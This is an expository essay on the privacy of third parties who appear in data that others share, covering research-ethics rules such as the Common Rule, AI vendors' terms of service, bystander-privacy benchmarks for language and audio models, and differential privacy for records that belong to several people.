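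Later accounts of a shutdown lasting nearly a year combine these two stages. They can also suggest that the father's complaint was the only cause, although Amber's *Case at VCU Brings Ethics To Forefront* described the suspension as one of a series of enforcement actions over 14 months. The case is therefore weak support for the view that everyone a volunteer describes is a research subject, but it does show that regulators expected ethics boards to consider whether they are.

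Some researchers reacted by no longer collecting information about relatives. VCU News' *National forum will debate 'third party' research data* (2001) quotes a director of the twin registry, who feared that new consent rules would stifle important work. He said family histories had helped to show that breast cancer runs in families. *Secondary subjects still need IRB consideration* (2003) reports that the University of Minnesota's board kept approving studies that collected information about relatives, but began to record a formal decision to waive the relatives' consent instead of leaving the waiver implied.

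### Private and identifiable

The Common Rule, the regulation behind the dispute, governs research supported by US federal agencies. It requires researchers to get informed consent from each human subject unless an exemption applies or the ethics board waives the requirement. Under the current wording, in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a living person can become a subject without ever meeting a researcher, if the researcher "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates" private, identifiable information about that person.

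Information is private if it concerns behaviour in a setting where the person can reasonably expect that nobody is watching or recording. It is also private if the person provided it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect that nobody will make it public. Information is identifiable if the researcher can readily work out who it is about.

Ben and Carla's messages fit this definition well, since they wrote them for relatives and the messages carry their names. The neighbour probably thought nobody was recording her balcony, but a researcher who hears an unknown voice can't readily tell whose it is. Dev's diagnosis is identifiable if his name is next to it, and private if he told Carla about it in confidence.

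The father's case was harder on both points. The American Society of Human Genetics suggested that the questionnaire could identify him without his name, because the researchers knew whose father he was. But it also suggested that a daughter's knowledge of her father's health is not strictly private, since the family already shares it, and that her answer is only hearsay. Fisher (2006), in *Privacy and Ethics in Pediatric Environmental Health Research*, endorses the reply that researchers who use second-hand reports have to show that they are accurate, so they can't also dismiss them as too unreliable to hurt anyone when someone raises privacy.

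The word "generates" matters for Esha. Geneticists use Mendelian imputation to reconstruct a missing parent's genes from those of the children and, if available, the other parent. Van de Weijer and colleagues argue that if only one parent is missing, the result is identifiable data about that parent, who should be asked for consent. If both are missing, the method produces a combined figure that matches no actual person. By this reasoning, a study that used the family chat to assign Esha a genetic risk would make her a subject, but one that only stored the chat might not.

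### The advice of 2001 and 2002

After the Virginia case, two federal bodies advised the government on people whom volunteers describe: a panel at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and the National Human Research Protections Advisory Committee. The committee's statement, *Clarification of the Status of Third Parties When Referenced by Human Subjects* (2002), carries a notice that it doesn't represent official policy. The NIH panel's recommendations were also only advice. Relias Media's report describes the panel's recommendations and the stricter practice of VCU's own board for social research.

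| Question | NIH panel, 2001 | Advisory committee, 2002 | VCU's board after the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a mention alone make someone a subject? | No | No | No |
| Do the words "her father" identify him, if researchers know the daughter? | Not readily | The board decides | Yes |
| Is what she says about his health private? | Not if it helps explain her own life | The board decides, considering sensitivity and possible harm | Often, but the board looks at each case |

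The NIH panel's approach would keep most family histories outside the consent rules. Felice Levine, who co-chaired the committee's working group on social research, defended it by saying that asking her how her father's early heart attack had shaped her life is very different from asking her for his medical record. The approach is less convincing when a description reveals much more about the other person than about the speaker. VCU's board objected that if researchers know a person's name, that person's mother is identifiable too, because each person has only one.

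The committee instead gave ethics boards four factors to consider:

- how much information the study collects about the other person
- how sensitive it is and whether it could cause harm
- whether researchers can record it in a way that protects the person's identity
- whether treating that person as a subject could affect the rights or welfare of the original volunteer

### Applying the four factors to Dev

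Suppose Alice gives her conversation to a university team that studies how people use chatbots to handle family arguments. The conversation contains little information about Dev, perhaps one message. That hardly matters here, because someone can lose a job or an insurance policy over a single diagnosis, and Dev's diagnosis also has implications for his relatives.

The team could easily protect his identity by replacing his name and illness with "a relative is unwell", and it would still learn almost everything the chat shows about the argument. The effect on Alice is a reason not to contact him, since the request would reveal what she and Carla had done. Levine gives a more serious example, in which researchers would endanger an abused spouse by telling the abuser about the study.

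Dev should therefore count as a subject if the team keeps Carla's message as she wrote it, but not if software removes his name and diagnosis before any researcher receives the chat. The removal has to come first because the rule applies as soon as a researcher obtains the information. Removal also seems better for Dev, because as a subject he would either receive an awkward letter or have his consent waived without ever hearing about it.

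The NIH panel's advice might lead to the same answer for a different reason. Dev's diagnosis explains nothing about Alice's life unless the quarrel was about the illness, so it is hard to call the diagnosis background. Carla's message is also a document in someone else's words, so it falls somewhere between Levine's two cases.

The four factors fit a vendor's stored chats less well. The committee wrote them for information that a volunteer gives a researcher about someone else. It excluded information gathered indirectly, such as by reading medical charts, because it thought the existing regulation already covered that. Searching a vendor's archive is closer to reading charts, so the ethics board would have to apply the definition of a subject directly.

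### Waiving consent for a million conversations

If the team now has a federal grant to study a million stored conversations, it may not need a waiver. One exemption covers existing records if the researchers record the information in a form that doesn't readily identify anyone and don't contact or try to re-identify the people concerned. A team that meets these conditions needs nobody's consent, though how well software can remove identifying details from chats is a separate question.

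Another exemption covers identifiable private information that is publicly available. Read literally, it would let researchers study a public collection of chats in which a user had pasted a friend's private email, even though the friend never agreed to its publication.

If neither exemption applies, the board can waive consent only if it finds that all five of these conditions hold:

1. The research poses no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
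2. The team could not practicably do the research without the waiver.
3. The team could not practicably do it without identifiable information.
4. The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, the team will give the subjects more information afterwards.

A risk is minimal if it is no greater than the risks of daily life or of routine examinations and tests. Suppose a study uses conversations that describe 100,000 identifiable people, and gives each of them a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm. That might pass as an everyday risk for each person, but the study would seriously harm about ten people on average. If the risks were independent, the chance of harming nobody would be 0.9999^100,000, or about 0.005 per cent. In practice, one leak could expose everybody at once, so the most likely outcomes are no harm or a great deal of harm.

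The definition doesn't specify whether a board should look at each person's risk or at the total. The bioethicist Nir Eyal raised a similar point at a federal workshop in 2021, described in OHRP's *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021). He noted that the more third parties a study involves, the greater the chance that something bad will happen to one of them. (OHRP, the Office for Human Research Protections, succeeded the office that investigated VCU.)

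Risk also varies widely between conversations, which an average doesn't show. "My brother is visiting" carries almost no risk, while an accusation of violence might carry a lot. Fisher suggests comparing what a study reveals with what doctors or schools routinely ask. Doctors often ask about illness in the family, which supports the team's case, but she adds that federal law may protect medical and school records better than it protects research data.

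**Practicability.** The team could hardly trace 100,000 people, many of whom appear only by first name. But Van de Weijer and colleagues warn that researchers shouldn't skip consent merely because asking takes time and money. The team might also be able to leave these people out, depending on what it is studying. A study of how users ask for help with spreadsheets would lose very little by dropping every conversation that mentions another person, but a study of family arguments would lose almost all of its data.

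The condition on identifiable information is probably the hardest to meet, because a study of how families argue rarely needs anyone's real name. If the team can remove the names, it must, and the exemption for unidentifiable records may then apply. The team could argue that no software will find every name in a million chats, but the more names it expects to miss, the harder it is to claim that the risk is minimal.

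**Rights and welfare.** The father in Virginia argued that the survey violated his privacy and so adversely affected his rights. If failing to ask someone always counted as an adverse effect, no board could waive consent, so the condition must require something more. One clear case is a person who has already refused. The rule bars a waiver for people who declined to give broad consent to storage and future research on their information. That would protect Alice if a researcher had asked her and she had said no, but it wouldn't protect Dev, because nobody asked him.

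The Danish project iPsych shows that a study can inform many people after it has used their data. It studies mental disorders using blood samples taken from newborns, under a waiver of consent that an ethics committee granted in 2012. In June 2025, after criticism, everyone in the study received a notice and the chance to opt out of future research. They had national registration numbers, which presumably made them easier to notify. An AI team that has only the name "Dev" from someone else's conversation can do little more than publish a general notice.

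A board could reasonably grant the waiver for most of the million conversations if the team first filtered out health details and accusations about named people. It should be much more reluctant if a study needs that information, because including it makes the risk hard to call minimal.

### Donated chat histories

Studies that collect chat histories from volunteers face these questions on a smaller scale. One team that collected ChatGPT histories in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan used a script in each donor's browser to remove names and email addresses before the upload. Removing them at that stage is right under the Common Rule's definition, because the researchers never obtain what the script removes. They still received descriptions of workplaces and other people. If a team knows who the donor is, "my manager" may point to one person. VCU's board would probably treat that as identifying,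 and the NIH panel would not.

A few donors can expose many other people. Karnam and colleagues collected conversation histories from 300 donors, and roughly 106,000 of the exchanges touched on family or friends, though many of these must concern the same relatives.

At the 2021 workshop, the health researcher David Lounsbury recommended further precautions for interviews, social media posts and other texts. He said researchers should remove health information that could identify someone, and staff who label the material should search for relevant passages instead of reading whole transcripts. He also advised checking with the people in a study before publishing the results. Searching for passages would especially suit donated chats, since a researcher interested in arguments would not need to open a message about an illness.

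A donated group chat is more difficult than a chatbot history because people other than the donor wrote most of it. VCU's board has a procedure for recruiting a volunteer's relatives that researchers could adapt. The volunteer passes on information from the researchers about the study, and the relatives decide whether to come forward. Alice could send Ben and Carla a similar invitation, and a script could keep only the messages of those who accept. But if Carla accepted, the researchers would also receive what she wrote about Dev.

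### Why the rule fits AI vendors poorly

The Common Rule doesn't cover most of what AI vendors do. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) explains that the rule governs research that federal agencies support, and that it defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A vendor that trains a model on Alice's chat to improve its product can argue that this isn't research under that definition. A university team that studied the same chat with federal money would have to satisfy an ethics board.

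The advice of 2001 and 2002 also assumed that a researcher decides what to ask. A board can then remove unnecessary questions, and a trained interviewer can avoid writing down names. A general chatbot has no set list of questions, and its users may tell it anything. A board also can't read a million conversations, so it would have to judge the vendor's filters and access rules and rely on audits to check whether they work.

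A more serious gap is that, under the rule, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge that research produces. If an insurer used a model trained on family chats to set prices, the harm would probably fall outside the board's review. Ethics review can therefore protect Dev from careless handling of his diagnosis without addressing Viljoen's concern about effects on whole groups.

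The regulation may soon change. In September 2026, Gill reported in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* that HHS had listed a planned revision.

### Disagreements at the 2021 workshop

Almost twenty years after the committee's statement, speakers at the OHRP workshop still disagreed about what researchers owe to people who are not subjects. Federal rules gave those people almost no protection, apart from special provisions for fetuses. Many of the examples were medical, such as a volunteer who infects a partner, but the disagreements also matter for chat logs.

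One disagreement was about which third parties count. David Resnik, a bioethicist at the NIH, wanted boards to consider only identifiable third parties, because considering everyone else starts to look like making policy for the public. Seema Shah, a professor of medical ethics, and Donn Colby, an HIV researcher, disagreed. Colby described two cases in which volunteers had infected regular partners whom the researchers knew, and warned that infections of casual partners could go unnoticed. Under Resnik's limit, boards would consider Dev if his name were in the chat, but not a stranger about whom a model later infers something.

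Speakers also proposed different limits on risk. Holly Fernandez Lynch, who teaches medical ethics, had served on a panel that wanted a proposed Zika infection study to pose near-zero risk to third parties. She told the workshop that this limit would give third parties more protection than research subjects get when a board waives their consent, so minimal risk seemed a better limit. She also considered a looser standard from negligence law, which lets people impose reasonable risks on others without consent. Whether a risk is reasonable depends partly on whether a safer method was available.

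Her talk was about physical harm, but the same standards can apply to private information. All three probably require a researcher to delete Dev's diagnosis from a study of family arguments, since deleting it is easy and takes little away from the study. They differ more over Ben and Carla's messages, which the study needs. A near-zero limit might rule those messages out, while the other two standards could allow them with good safeguards.

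The workshop did not settle whether a third party should be able to stop someone else from taking part. Fernandez Lynch called this one of the hardest cases when researchers know who is at risk. Shah saw no good moral distinction between third parties and subjects who haven't consented, which suggests giving both the same protection. But if that protection included a right to refuse, Ben could prevent Alice from telling a researcher about her own family. The philosopher Jonathan Herington thought that some risks, such as those to a person's body or conscience, might justify an individual veto, and that society needs a fair procedure for deciding the rest.

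## Making users responsible for the people they mention

An ethics board considers the people in a study before the research begins. AI vendors mostly leave this to the account holder, who promises in the terms of service that she has the right to share whatever she enters. If vendors could rely on that promise, they would not need to consider Dev, because Alice would already have his agreement to share what she enters about him.

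### The promise in the terms

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, require users to warrant, or contractually promise, that they have "all rights, licenses, and permissions needed to provide Input to our Services". Anthropic asks its users for a similar warranty covering the permissions "necessary for us to process the Inputs under our Terms", and has them promise that submitting the material breaks no law. Fisher Phillips' *New Lawsuit Highlights Concerns About AI Notetakers* says that the notetaker company Otter allegedly tells customers to "make sure you have the necessary permissions". Michigan Public (2025) reports that when an Otter customer joins someone else's meeting, the software typically asks the host for permission to record, but by default does not ask everyone else.

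The warranty is useful to the vendor. If Dev complained, the vendor could say that Alice had misled it and could close her account for breaking the terms. OpenAI also requires businesses, but not individual consumers, to cover its costs if an outsider sues over what they entered.

The warranty does almost nothing for Dev. If he has a claim over the news of his illness and Alice never asked him, her promise is false and the vendor still lacks his permission. If he has no claim, the promise adds nothing. It could help him only by prompting Alice to ask him or to leave him out.

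A vendor also has good reason to doubt the promise. Family or friends came up in about one in eight of the ChatGPT exchanges that Karnam and colleagues collected, and users are unlikely to have asked those people's permission in more than a few cases. European regulators have said that a chatbot company can't defend itself by pointing to terms that tell users not to enter personal data, and a promise that everyone clicks through looks like an equally weak defence.

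Business customers give the same warranty in OpenAI's *Business Terms*, but there OpenAI agrees not to use their content to improve its services. They therefore vouch only for the use of that content in providing the service and for a few related purposes. A consumer who leaves the training setting on vouches for more than a company with a legal department does, because her warranty also covers putting her relatives' messages into a training set.

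### Whether Alice is the right person to ask

A vendor can reasonably argue that the responsibility should fall on Alice. Unlike the vendor, which receives millions of chats from strangers, she knows the people in the chat, can ask them, and chose to share what they wrote.

Alice knows Ben and Carla, and could probably guess that Carla would hate a stranger reading her messages. Dev's wishes are harder for her to judge, since she may not know how Carla learned of his illness or whether he wanted it kept quiet. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that a typical sender's limits are a poor guide to what a particular person wants, although knowing Dev should help. Alice may not think of Esha at all, and may never have noticed the neighbour's voice.

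Alice can easily text Ben and Carla, but she probably doesn't know enough to ask for their consent properly. She would have to explain how long the vendor keeps chats, who may read them and what training involves. Asking could also reveal what Carla had done or alert a violent Ben, just as a request from the vendor could.

She chose to paste the chat because she wanted advice. The vendor decided to train on consumer chats by default, though it could have answered her question without doing so. Her choice is a good reason to hold her responsible for what she showed the chatbot, but not for what the vendor later did with it.

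Alice knows better than anyone else whether Dev's illness had anything to do with the quarrel. If it didn't, she can delete the message about his illness before she pastes the rest. A filter might detect a diagnosis, but it would often be unable to determine whether the advice depends on it. Expecting Alice to delete the message seems fair, provided she thinks of it.

### Three things a user has to do

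Kamleitner and Mitchell, in *Your Data Is My Data*, explain why people often don't think of others when sharing information about them. Over a year, they collected stories in which one person passed on something belonging to another, from leaked secrets to borrowed pens, and asked what would have prevented each case. They concluded that the person sharing has to realise they are handing something over, then recognise that other people have a stake in it, and then respect those people's rights. Respect can mean not sharing, asking first, or altering the material so it no longer identifies anyone.

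The running example is Jane, who installs a weather app and lets it read her contacts. She would probably refuse to give a stranger in the street her mother's phone number, but she gives it to the app because all three steps are harder online. One tap transfers the data and leaves no visible trace, so she may not realise she has shared anything. The app asks for "your contacts", which makes them sound like hers. And everyone else installs such apps, so doing it doesn't feel disrespectful.

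Alice is better placed than Jane for the first two steps. She selects the messages, copies them and pastes them in, so she must know she is sending them somewhere, and Ben and Carla's names are on them. She may not realise that the transfer continues after she gets her answer, when the vendor stores the chat and perhaps trains on it. She may also feel entitled to the messages because they arrived on her phone and concern her own family. Kamleitner and Mitchell's evidence can't show how often people fail at each step, because they gathered examples from conversations, the media and online forums rather than taking a sample. It does suggest that a warranty is poorly suited to helping Alice, since it sits in a document she probably hasn't read and doesn't mention any particular person.

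Some remedies Kamleitner and Mitchell propose would make that promise more visible. Before taking data, an app could show how much it will take, preview some of it, or ask "Do you have distribution rights?" They also suggest automatic messages asking the other people for permission, which would work for a holiday photo but not for Dev's diagnosis.

They have more confidence in taking the work away from users. Devices could screen out other people's data, and software assistants or paid data managers could handle permissions. One reason is that users would otherwise have to ask so many people. They cite an average of 634 phone contacts per American. They also mention a German case against someone who had shared other people's data through WhatsApp, and point out that if everyone had to get consent for everything their phones share, people would have to take their friends and family to court.

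### An experiment with a tick-box

Franz and Benlian (2022), in *Exploring interdependent privacy*, tested a version of the promise that users see when an app asks for their contacts. They recruited 330 Instagram users in the EU and asked them to imagine that the app had requested access to their address book. About half saw a screenshot of Instagram's real request. The others saw the same request with a warning in red that it covered their contacts' phone numbers, email addresses and birthdays. To allow access, they had to tick a box confirming that they had their contacts' consent. Everyone then chose whether to allow access and explained why.

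| | Ordinary request | Request with warning and tick-box |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 166 | 164 |
| Allowed access | 31 (18.7%) | 13 (7.9%) |
| Refused, citing their contacts' rights | 8 | 33 |
| Refused, citing their own privacy from Instagram | 71 | 75 |

The share of people who allowed access fell by about 58 per cent, or 11 percentage points. Because so few people in either group shared, the true difference could plausibly be between about 4 and 18 points. The paper's headline figure, a 62 per cent fall in the likelihood of sharing, is the fall in the odds (the number who shared divided by the number who refused).

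The warning seems to have made people think about their contacts, since the number who mentioned them rose from 8 to 33. That increase is larger than the drop in sharing, so some of those who cited their contacts would probably have refused anyway. Questionnaire answers also fit Kamleitner and Mitchell's account. People who saw the warning scored about 0.4 points higher, on seven-point scales, on realising that data would move and on recognising that it belonged to others. But some of the rise in recognition did not come through realisation, so the steps may not come in a strict order.

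The 13 people who ticked the box had no opportunity to ask anyone during the survey, and few are likely to have already had consent from everyone in their address books. Nine of them said they wanted an easy way to find people or gain followers. The tick-box put some people off sharing, but it produced little reliable evidence that those who went ahead had their contacts' consent. A vendor that adopts a tick-box should treat it as a reminder and not as permission from Dev.

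Franz and Benlian acknowledge that the choice was hypothetical and that they tested the warning, the list of data and the tick-box together, so nobody knows which of them worked. People also get used to warnings. The results may not carry over well to chatbots, because over 80 per cent of participants refused even the ordinary request, and many of them didn't want the feature, whereas Alice badly wants advice. A warning might lead her to replace some names, which would be good, or to give up, which could be bad if she is afraid of Ben. A better prompt would point to the sentence about Dev's illness and offer to remove only that sentence.

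### What doorbell cameras show about the same promise

Makers of home security cameras have been passing responsibility to their customers for years. In *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes*, Liu, Acs and Biczók (2025) rated the privacy policies of 20 leading video doorbell and camera brands on six points to see how they treated visitors, neighbours and passers-by.

All 20 policies got full marks on the four points that mainly concern customers: the data collected, the customer's control over it, storage and sharing, and legal compliance. Eleven clearly acknowledged that the device might record bystanders, five did so partly, and four didn't. (The paper's text describes the policies that mention bystanders as a minority, which doesn't match its own table.) None got full marks for giving bystanders a practical way to find out about the recording, object or seek redress; eight got partial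 marks and 12 got none.

Many of the companies that did mention bystanders did so to pass responsibility for them to customers. Google Nest tells customers that "You (not Nest) are responsible" for complying with the law. EZVIZ goes further and, like the AI vendors, has customers warrant that they have "obtained the approval" of anyone whose information they submit. Liu and colleagues found few explanations of how a customer could do this. A homeowner can put up a sign for couriers but can hardly get approval from everyone who walks past.

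Two cases suggest a sensible division of responsibility. In *Fairhurst v. Woodard* (2021), a British court ruled for a woman whose neighbour's Ring cameras had captured images and sound from her property. Their microphones could pick up speech 20 metres away. The neighbour had decided where to put the cameras, so it made sense for him to answer for them, although Ring had designed the microphones. In 2023, Ring settled with the US Federal Trade Commission over employees and contractors who could watch customers' videos without consent, which camera owners could not have prevented. By the same reasoning, Alice is responsible for what she decides to paste into a chat, and the vendor is responsible if its staff read it.

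The researchers read the policies but did not test the devices, so some brands may protect bystanders better than their policies suggest. Liu and colleagues recommend features such as zones the camera never records, automatic masking of the property next door, and a light that shows when the camera is on. These work even if the owner never thinks about the neighbours.

### Whether the model can notice other people

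A chatbot might do something similar by recognising that a request involves other people and taking care with what it reveals. *IDP-Bench* tested whether models understand such situations well enough. It used 97 short stories, which a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, adapted from existing privacy scenarios so that each involved information about several people, such as a group photo or meeting notes. Each story came with a vague instruction to share something. Eight models whose weights anyone can download answered nine questions about each story, in five different wordings, and the two largest graded all the answers.

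Six of the eight models scored above 90 per cent at recognising that the information belonged to several people. But seven scored below 74 per cent at naming the other people affected, and five scored below 77 per cent at judging whether sharing would be appropriate.

The high scores are hard to interpret because the right answers never varied. Every story involved information about several people and described a breach of privacy norms, so the right answer was always yes on co-ownership and always no on appropriateness. A program that gave those answers without reading the stories would score 100 per cent on both. The results give some reason to worry that the models did something similar. The largest Qwen model got 91 to 96 per cent on appropriateness but only 61 to 64 per cent on naming the other people affected. The smallest model recognised shared ownership less than 4 per cent of the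 time, yet still judged about 65 per cent of the cases correctly.

A model that objects to everything would be useless to Alice, who can't describe a family argument without describing her family. A better test would pair each story with a near-identical one in which sharing was fine, because everyone had agreed or the recipient already knew. It would count unnecessary objections as errors.

The models were also old by June 2026, when the benchmark appeared. They came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, both released in 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current chatbots can do. The test would have a further limit even with newer models, because the researchers asked questions about sharing and gave the models nothing to share. Earlier work they cite found that good answers about privacy don't reliably predict what a model does when it carries out a task.

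### Training audio models to ignore the background

The neighbour on the balcony needs a different kind of help because Alice never meant to include her. In *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs*, Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that process sound directly can attend to one speaker without revealing anything about another. They used 200 recordings. Half were of pairs of people paid to read scripts set in places such as a café or a waiting room, one as the main speaker and the other as a bystander. The researchers made the other half by mixing a second, quieter voice into recordings of meetings.

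Each recording came with ten multiple-choice questions, five about each speaker, and every question included an option such as "I don't know". The researchers asked the model each question twice. The first time, it was supposed to answer everything. The second time, they told it to listen only to the main speaker, so "I don't know" became the right answer to any question about the bystander.

They then trained two open models on 3,768 further recordings, with examples of answering normally and of declining when told to ignore the bystander.

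| Model | Declined questions about the bystander when told to ignore them | Answered them correctly when not told to | Answered correctly about the main speaker while ignoring the bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio-2-mini, before and after training | 31.5% → 96.1% | 54.7% → 81.0% | 93.7% → 94.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-Omni 7B, before and after training | 47.6% → 93.8% | 48.2% → 82.0% | 95.5% → 92.7% |
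| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without this training | 59.2% | 65.5% | 97.0% |

The best trained model beat Gemini by 37 percentage points at declining (the abstract gives 47, which doesn't match the paper's results). When the models could reply freely instead of choosing from answer options, training still raised refusals from 48 to 96 per cent for one model and from 45 to 92 per cent for the other.

Unlike IDP-Bench, this test penalises a model that refuses everything. Zhan and colleagues combine four accuracies, for the two speakers with and without the instruction, into one score:

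score = 4 / (1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + 1/a₃ + 1/a₄)

A single low accuracy pulls the whole score down. Llama-Omni 2 declined 87 per cent of the questions about bystanders, but under the same instruction it answered only 33 per cent of those about the main speaker correctly, and it scored 34 per cent overall. The better of the two trained models scored 91.7 per cent and Gemini 75.8 per cent.

The method would help Alice's neighbour more than Ben. Ben is the main speaker on the voice note, so a model trained this way would answer questions about everything he said. The researchers also trained it for recordings with one main speaker and warn that it may fail when there are several, as in most family arguments.

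### Restraint in answering and what the vendor keeps

The middle column of results shows the main weakness of this approach. When nobody told them to ignore the bystander, both models understood her much better after training than before. They had learned to say nothing about her when given a particular instruction, so anyone who could send the recording without that instruction could ask what she said. Even when told to ignore her, the trained Qwen model picked the right answer about her 55 per cent of the time once the researchers removed the "I don't know" option, against 25 per cent for guessing.

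The same is true of text. Suppose a chatbot helps Alice with the quarrel without mentioning Dev's illness. The vendor still stores Carla's message in the chat, and a reviewer can read it. If the vendor trains a new model on the chat, the training rewards that model for predicting Carla's words, even if the old model never repeated them. Leaving the diagnosis out of the answer is still useful, especially if Alice later shows that answer to someone else.

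To protect Dev and the neighbour from the vendor too, software would have to remove their information before the vendor saves it, and ideally before it leaves Alice's phone. Removing it on the phone would require a model small enough to run there. The smallest model in *IDP-Bench* almost never recognised shared information, although newer small models are probably better. Software could also strip the background voice from the voice note before sending it. Zhan and colleagues tried a system that separated the main speaker's voice from the rest and passed only a transcript to GPT-4o, but enough of the bystander's speech survived for GPT-4o to answer about half of the questions about her.

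## Privacy guarantees when a record belongs to several people

Software has to find Dev's diagnosis before it can delete it from a chat, and it will sometimes fail. Differential privacy avoids this problem. It mathematically guarantees that training would produce almost the same model if one unit of the data, such as one person's records, changed or disappeared. A vendor could give this guarantee to people it can't name or contact, so it seems like a possible substitute for their consent. But the vendor has to decide what counts as one unit, which is difficult when a record involves several people.

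### What the guarantee limits

Training software picks records at random, and private training also adds random noise, so the same data can produce many different models. Each possible outcome has a probability, including a model that names Dev's illness when asked about him.

Call two datasets neighbours if they differ by one unit. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible models,

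P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ.

Epsilon (ε) limits the factor by which one unit can change a probability. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed this limit. The two datasets in the formula can be swapped, so it limits both increases and decreases in probability.

Suppose the unit is everything from Alice's account, and training without her data has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a model that names Dev's illness, perhaps by a lucky guess. If ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so adding her data can raise that chance to at most about 2.7 in 1,000, plus δ.

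In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026) call the protection strong when ε is at most 1 and reasonable when it is at most 10. At 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the formula would allow a 1 in 1,000 chance to become a certainty. The real change is often much smaller, because the formula has to hold for the worst possible dataset and for an attacker who knows every other record in it. Developers usually set δ below one divided by the number of units. For a million users, one common choice is about 1 in 4 million.

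The guarantee doesn't limit what a model learns from many people's chats combined. If thousands of chats show that an illness runs in families, a differentially private model can learn this and apply it to any family. A later user who mentions Dev's illness might then learn that his sister is at risk. This could happen even if Alice had never pasted her chat, so the guarantee doesn't protect Esha from it.

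### Which emails count as one person's

*It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) explains the choice of unit with a made-up set of five emails between four people, A, B, C and D. One email to B contains good wishes for B's recovery from surgery. Whether the guarantee covers the surgery depends on attribution, the decision about which people a training record belongs to.

| Unit | What the guarantee covers for B | What it leaves exposed |
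|---|---|---|
| One email | The text of any single email | A fact that recurs in several emails, such as B's religion |
| All emails B sent | Everything B wrote | The surgery, if other people mention it in emails to B |
| The text of all emails B sent or received (fixed-graph privacy) | Everything B wrote or read | Who exchanged emails with B, and what others wrote about B to each other |
| B and all emails B sent or received (node privacy) | Everything B wrote or read, and B's contacts | What others wrote about B to each other |

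The two strongest guarantees take their names from a graph of the dataset, in which each person is a point, or node, and each email is a line joining the people on it. Both guarantees attribute an email to its sender and all its recipients, but they define neighbouring datasets differently.

Under fixed-graph privacy, two datasets are neighbours if they contain the same number of emails, with the same people on each, and differ at most in the text of emails involving one particular person. Under node privacy, two datasets are neighbours if deleting one person and every email that person sent or received turns one into the other.

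With fixed-graph privacy, a company could tell B that its model would be nearly the same if someone had replaced the text of all B's emails before training. But it couldn't promise to hide that B and C write to each other. Bobocea and Smith (2026), in *Fully Node-Private Gradient Descent*, describe how this could expose someone. Suppose a messaging company trains a model to predict which users are likely to talk. An attacker could ask the model how likely B is to talk to each other user, then look for unusually high scores. This could reveal B's contacts even if every message in the training data had the same harmless text.

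That attack suits a model built to predict contacts, and chatbots are not built for that. Ganesh and colleagues think realistic attacks on their method are unlikely, because it selects emails without using their text and then trains without using information about who knows whom. For most families, the text of the messages is probably more sensitive than the list of people in the chat. But the list can be very sensitive if it shows that an employee has been writing to a trade union or a patient to a clinic.

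### At most two emails per person

If one email can change a model by a certain amount, a person on 1,000 emails can change it up to 1,000 times as much, and hiding that effect takes far more noise. Contribution bounding limits the effect by selecting a smaller set of emails before training, so that nobody is on more than a fixed number of them.

In the toy collection, the first email involves A and B, the second A, B and C, the third B and D, the fourth B and C, and the fifth C and D. Suppose the limit is two emails per person. B is on the first four emails, so the software can keep at most two of them. With the fifth, which doesn't involve B, the maximum is three. Ganesh and colleagues give the first, fourth and fifth as one such selection, in which A and D each appear once and B and C each appear twice.

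Finding the largest possible selection gets very hard with millions of emails. The problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that always solves it quickly. Ganesh and colleagues instead use a greedy algorithm, which never revisits a decision. It goes through the emails one at a time, starting with those that have the fewest people on them, and keeps each email unless someone on it has already reached the limit.

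| Order | Email | People | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | A, B | Keep |
| 2 | Third | B, D | Keep; B has now reached the limit |
| 3 | Fourth | B, C | Drop, because of B |
| 4 | Fifth | C, D | Keep |
| 5 | Second | A, B, C | Drop, because of B |

The algorithm finds three emails, the most possible here. It considers the only three-person email last, when B has no room left.

Processing a huge dataset one record at a time is slow, so *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that runs on many computers at once. In each round, the program proposes records for every person who is still below the limit, and it keeps a record only if it has proposed that record for everyone on it. If it took the five emails in their original order, it would keep the first, second and fifth, including the three-person email that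 the greedy algorithm drops.

Cohen-Addad and colleagues write that a record's owners must "unanimously agree", but the program makes the owners' proposals for them, usually from a random list, and only to keep count. The people themselves take no part, so they don't have the kind of veto that Carla might have over a group photo. A vendor that used this method would not have asked anyone for permission.

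### Clipping and noise

After selecting the emails, the software trains the model in many small steps. In the usual private method, each step has four parts:

1. Pick a random batch of the selected emails.
2. For each email, calculate the gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust the model's weights to predict that email better.
3. If the gradient's overall size is greater than a limit C, shrink it to C. This is called clipping.
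4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise, divide by the batch size, and adjust the weights by a small multiple of the result.

Clipping matters most for unusual text. The name of a rare illness is hard to predict, so its gradient is likely to be large. Without clipping, Carla's message could affect the model much more than a message about dinner. With clipping and a limit of two emails per person, one person's emails can add at most 2C to the total in any step. The noise has to be large enough to hide a change of that size over all of training.

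The noise also makes the model worse. With more emails, the software can average the noise over larger batches, so developers want the largest selection the limit allows.

### What the limit costs

Ganesh and colleagues tested this on 1.9 million abstracts of scientific papers, attributing each abstract to all its authors. They used the selected abstracts to train a small language model to fill in missing words. With a limit of two abstracts per author, the greedy algorithm kept 370,019, roughly a fifth of the collection. A much slower exact method kept 374,663, so almost all of the loss came from the limit itself.

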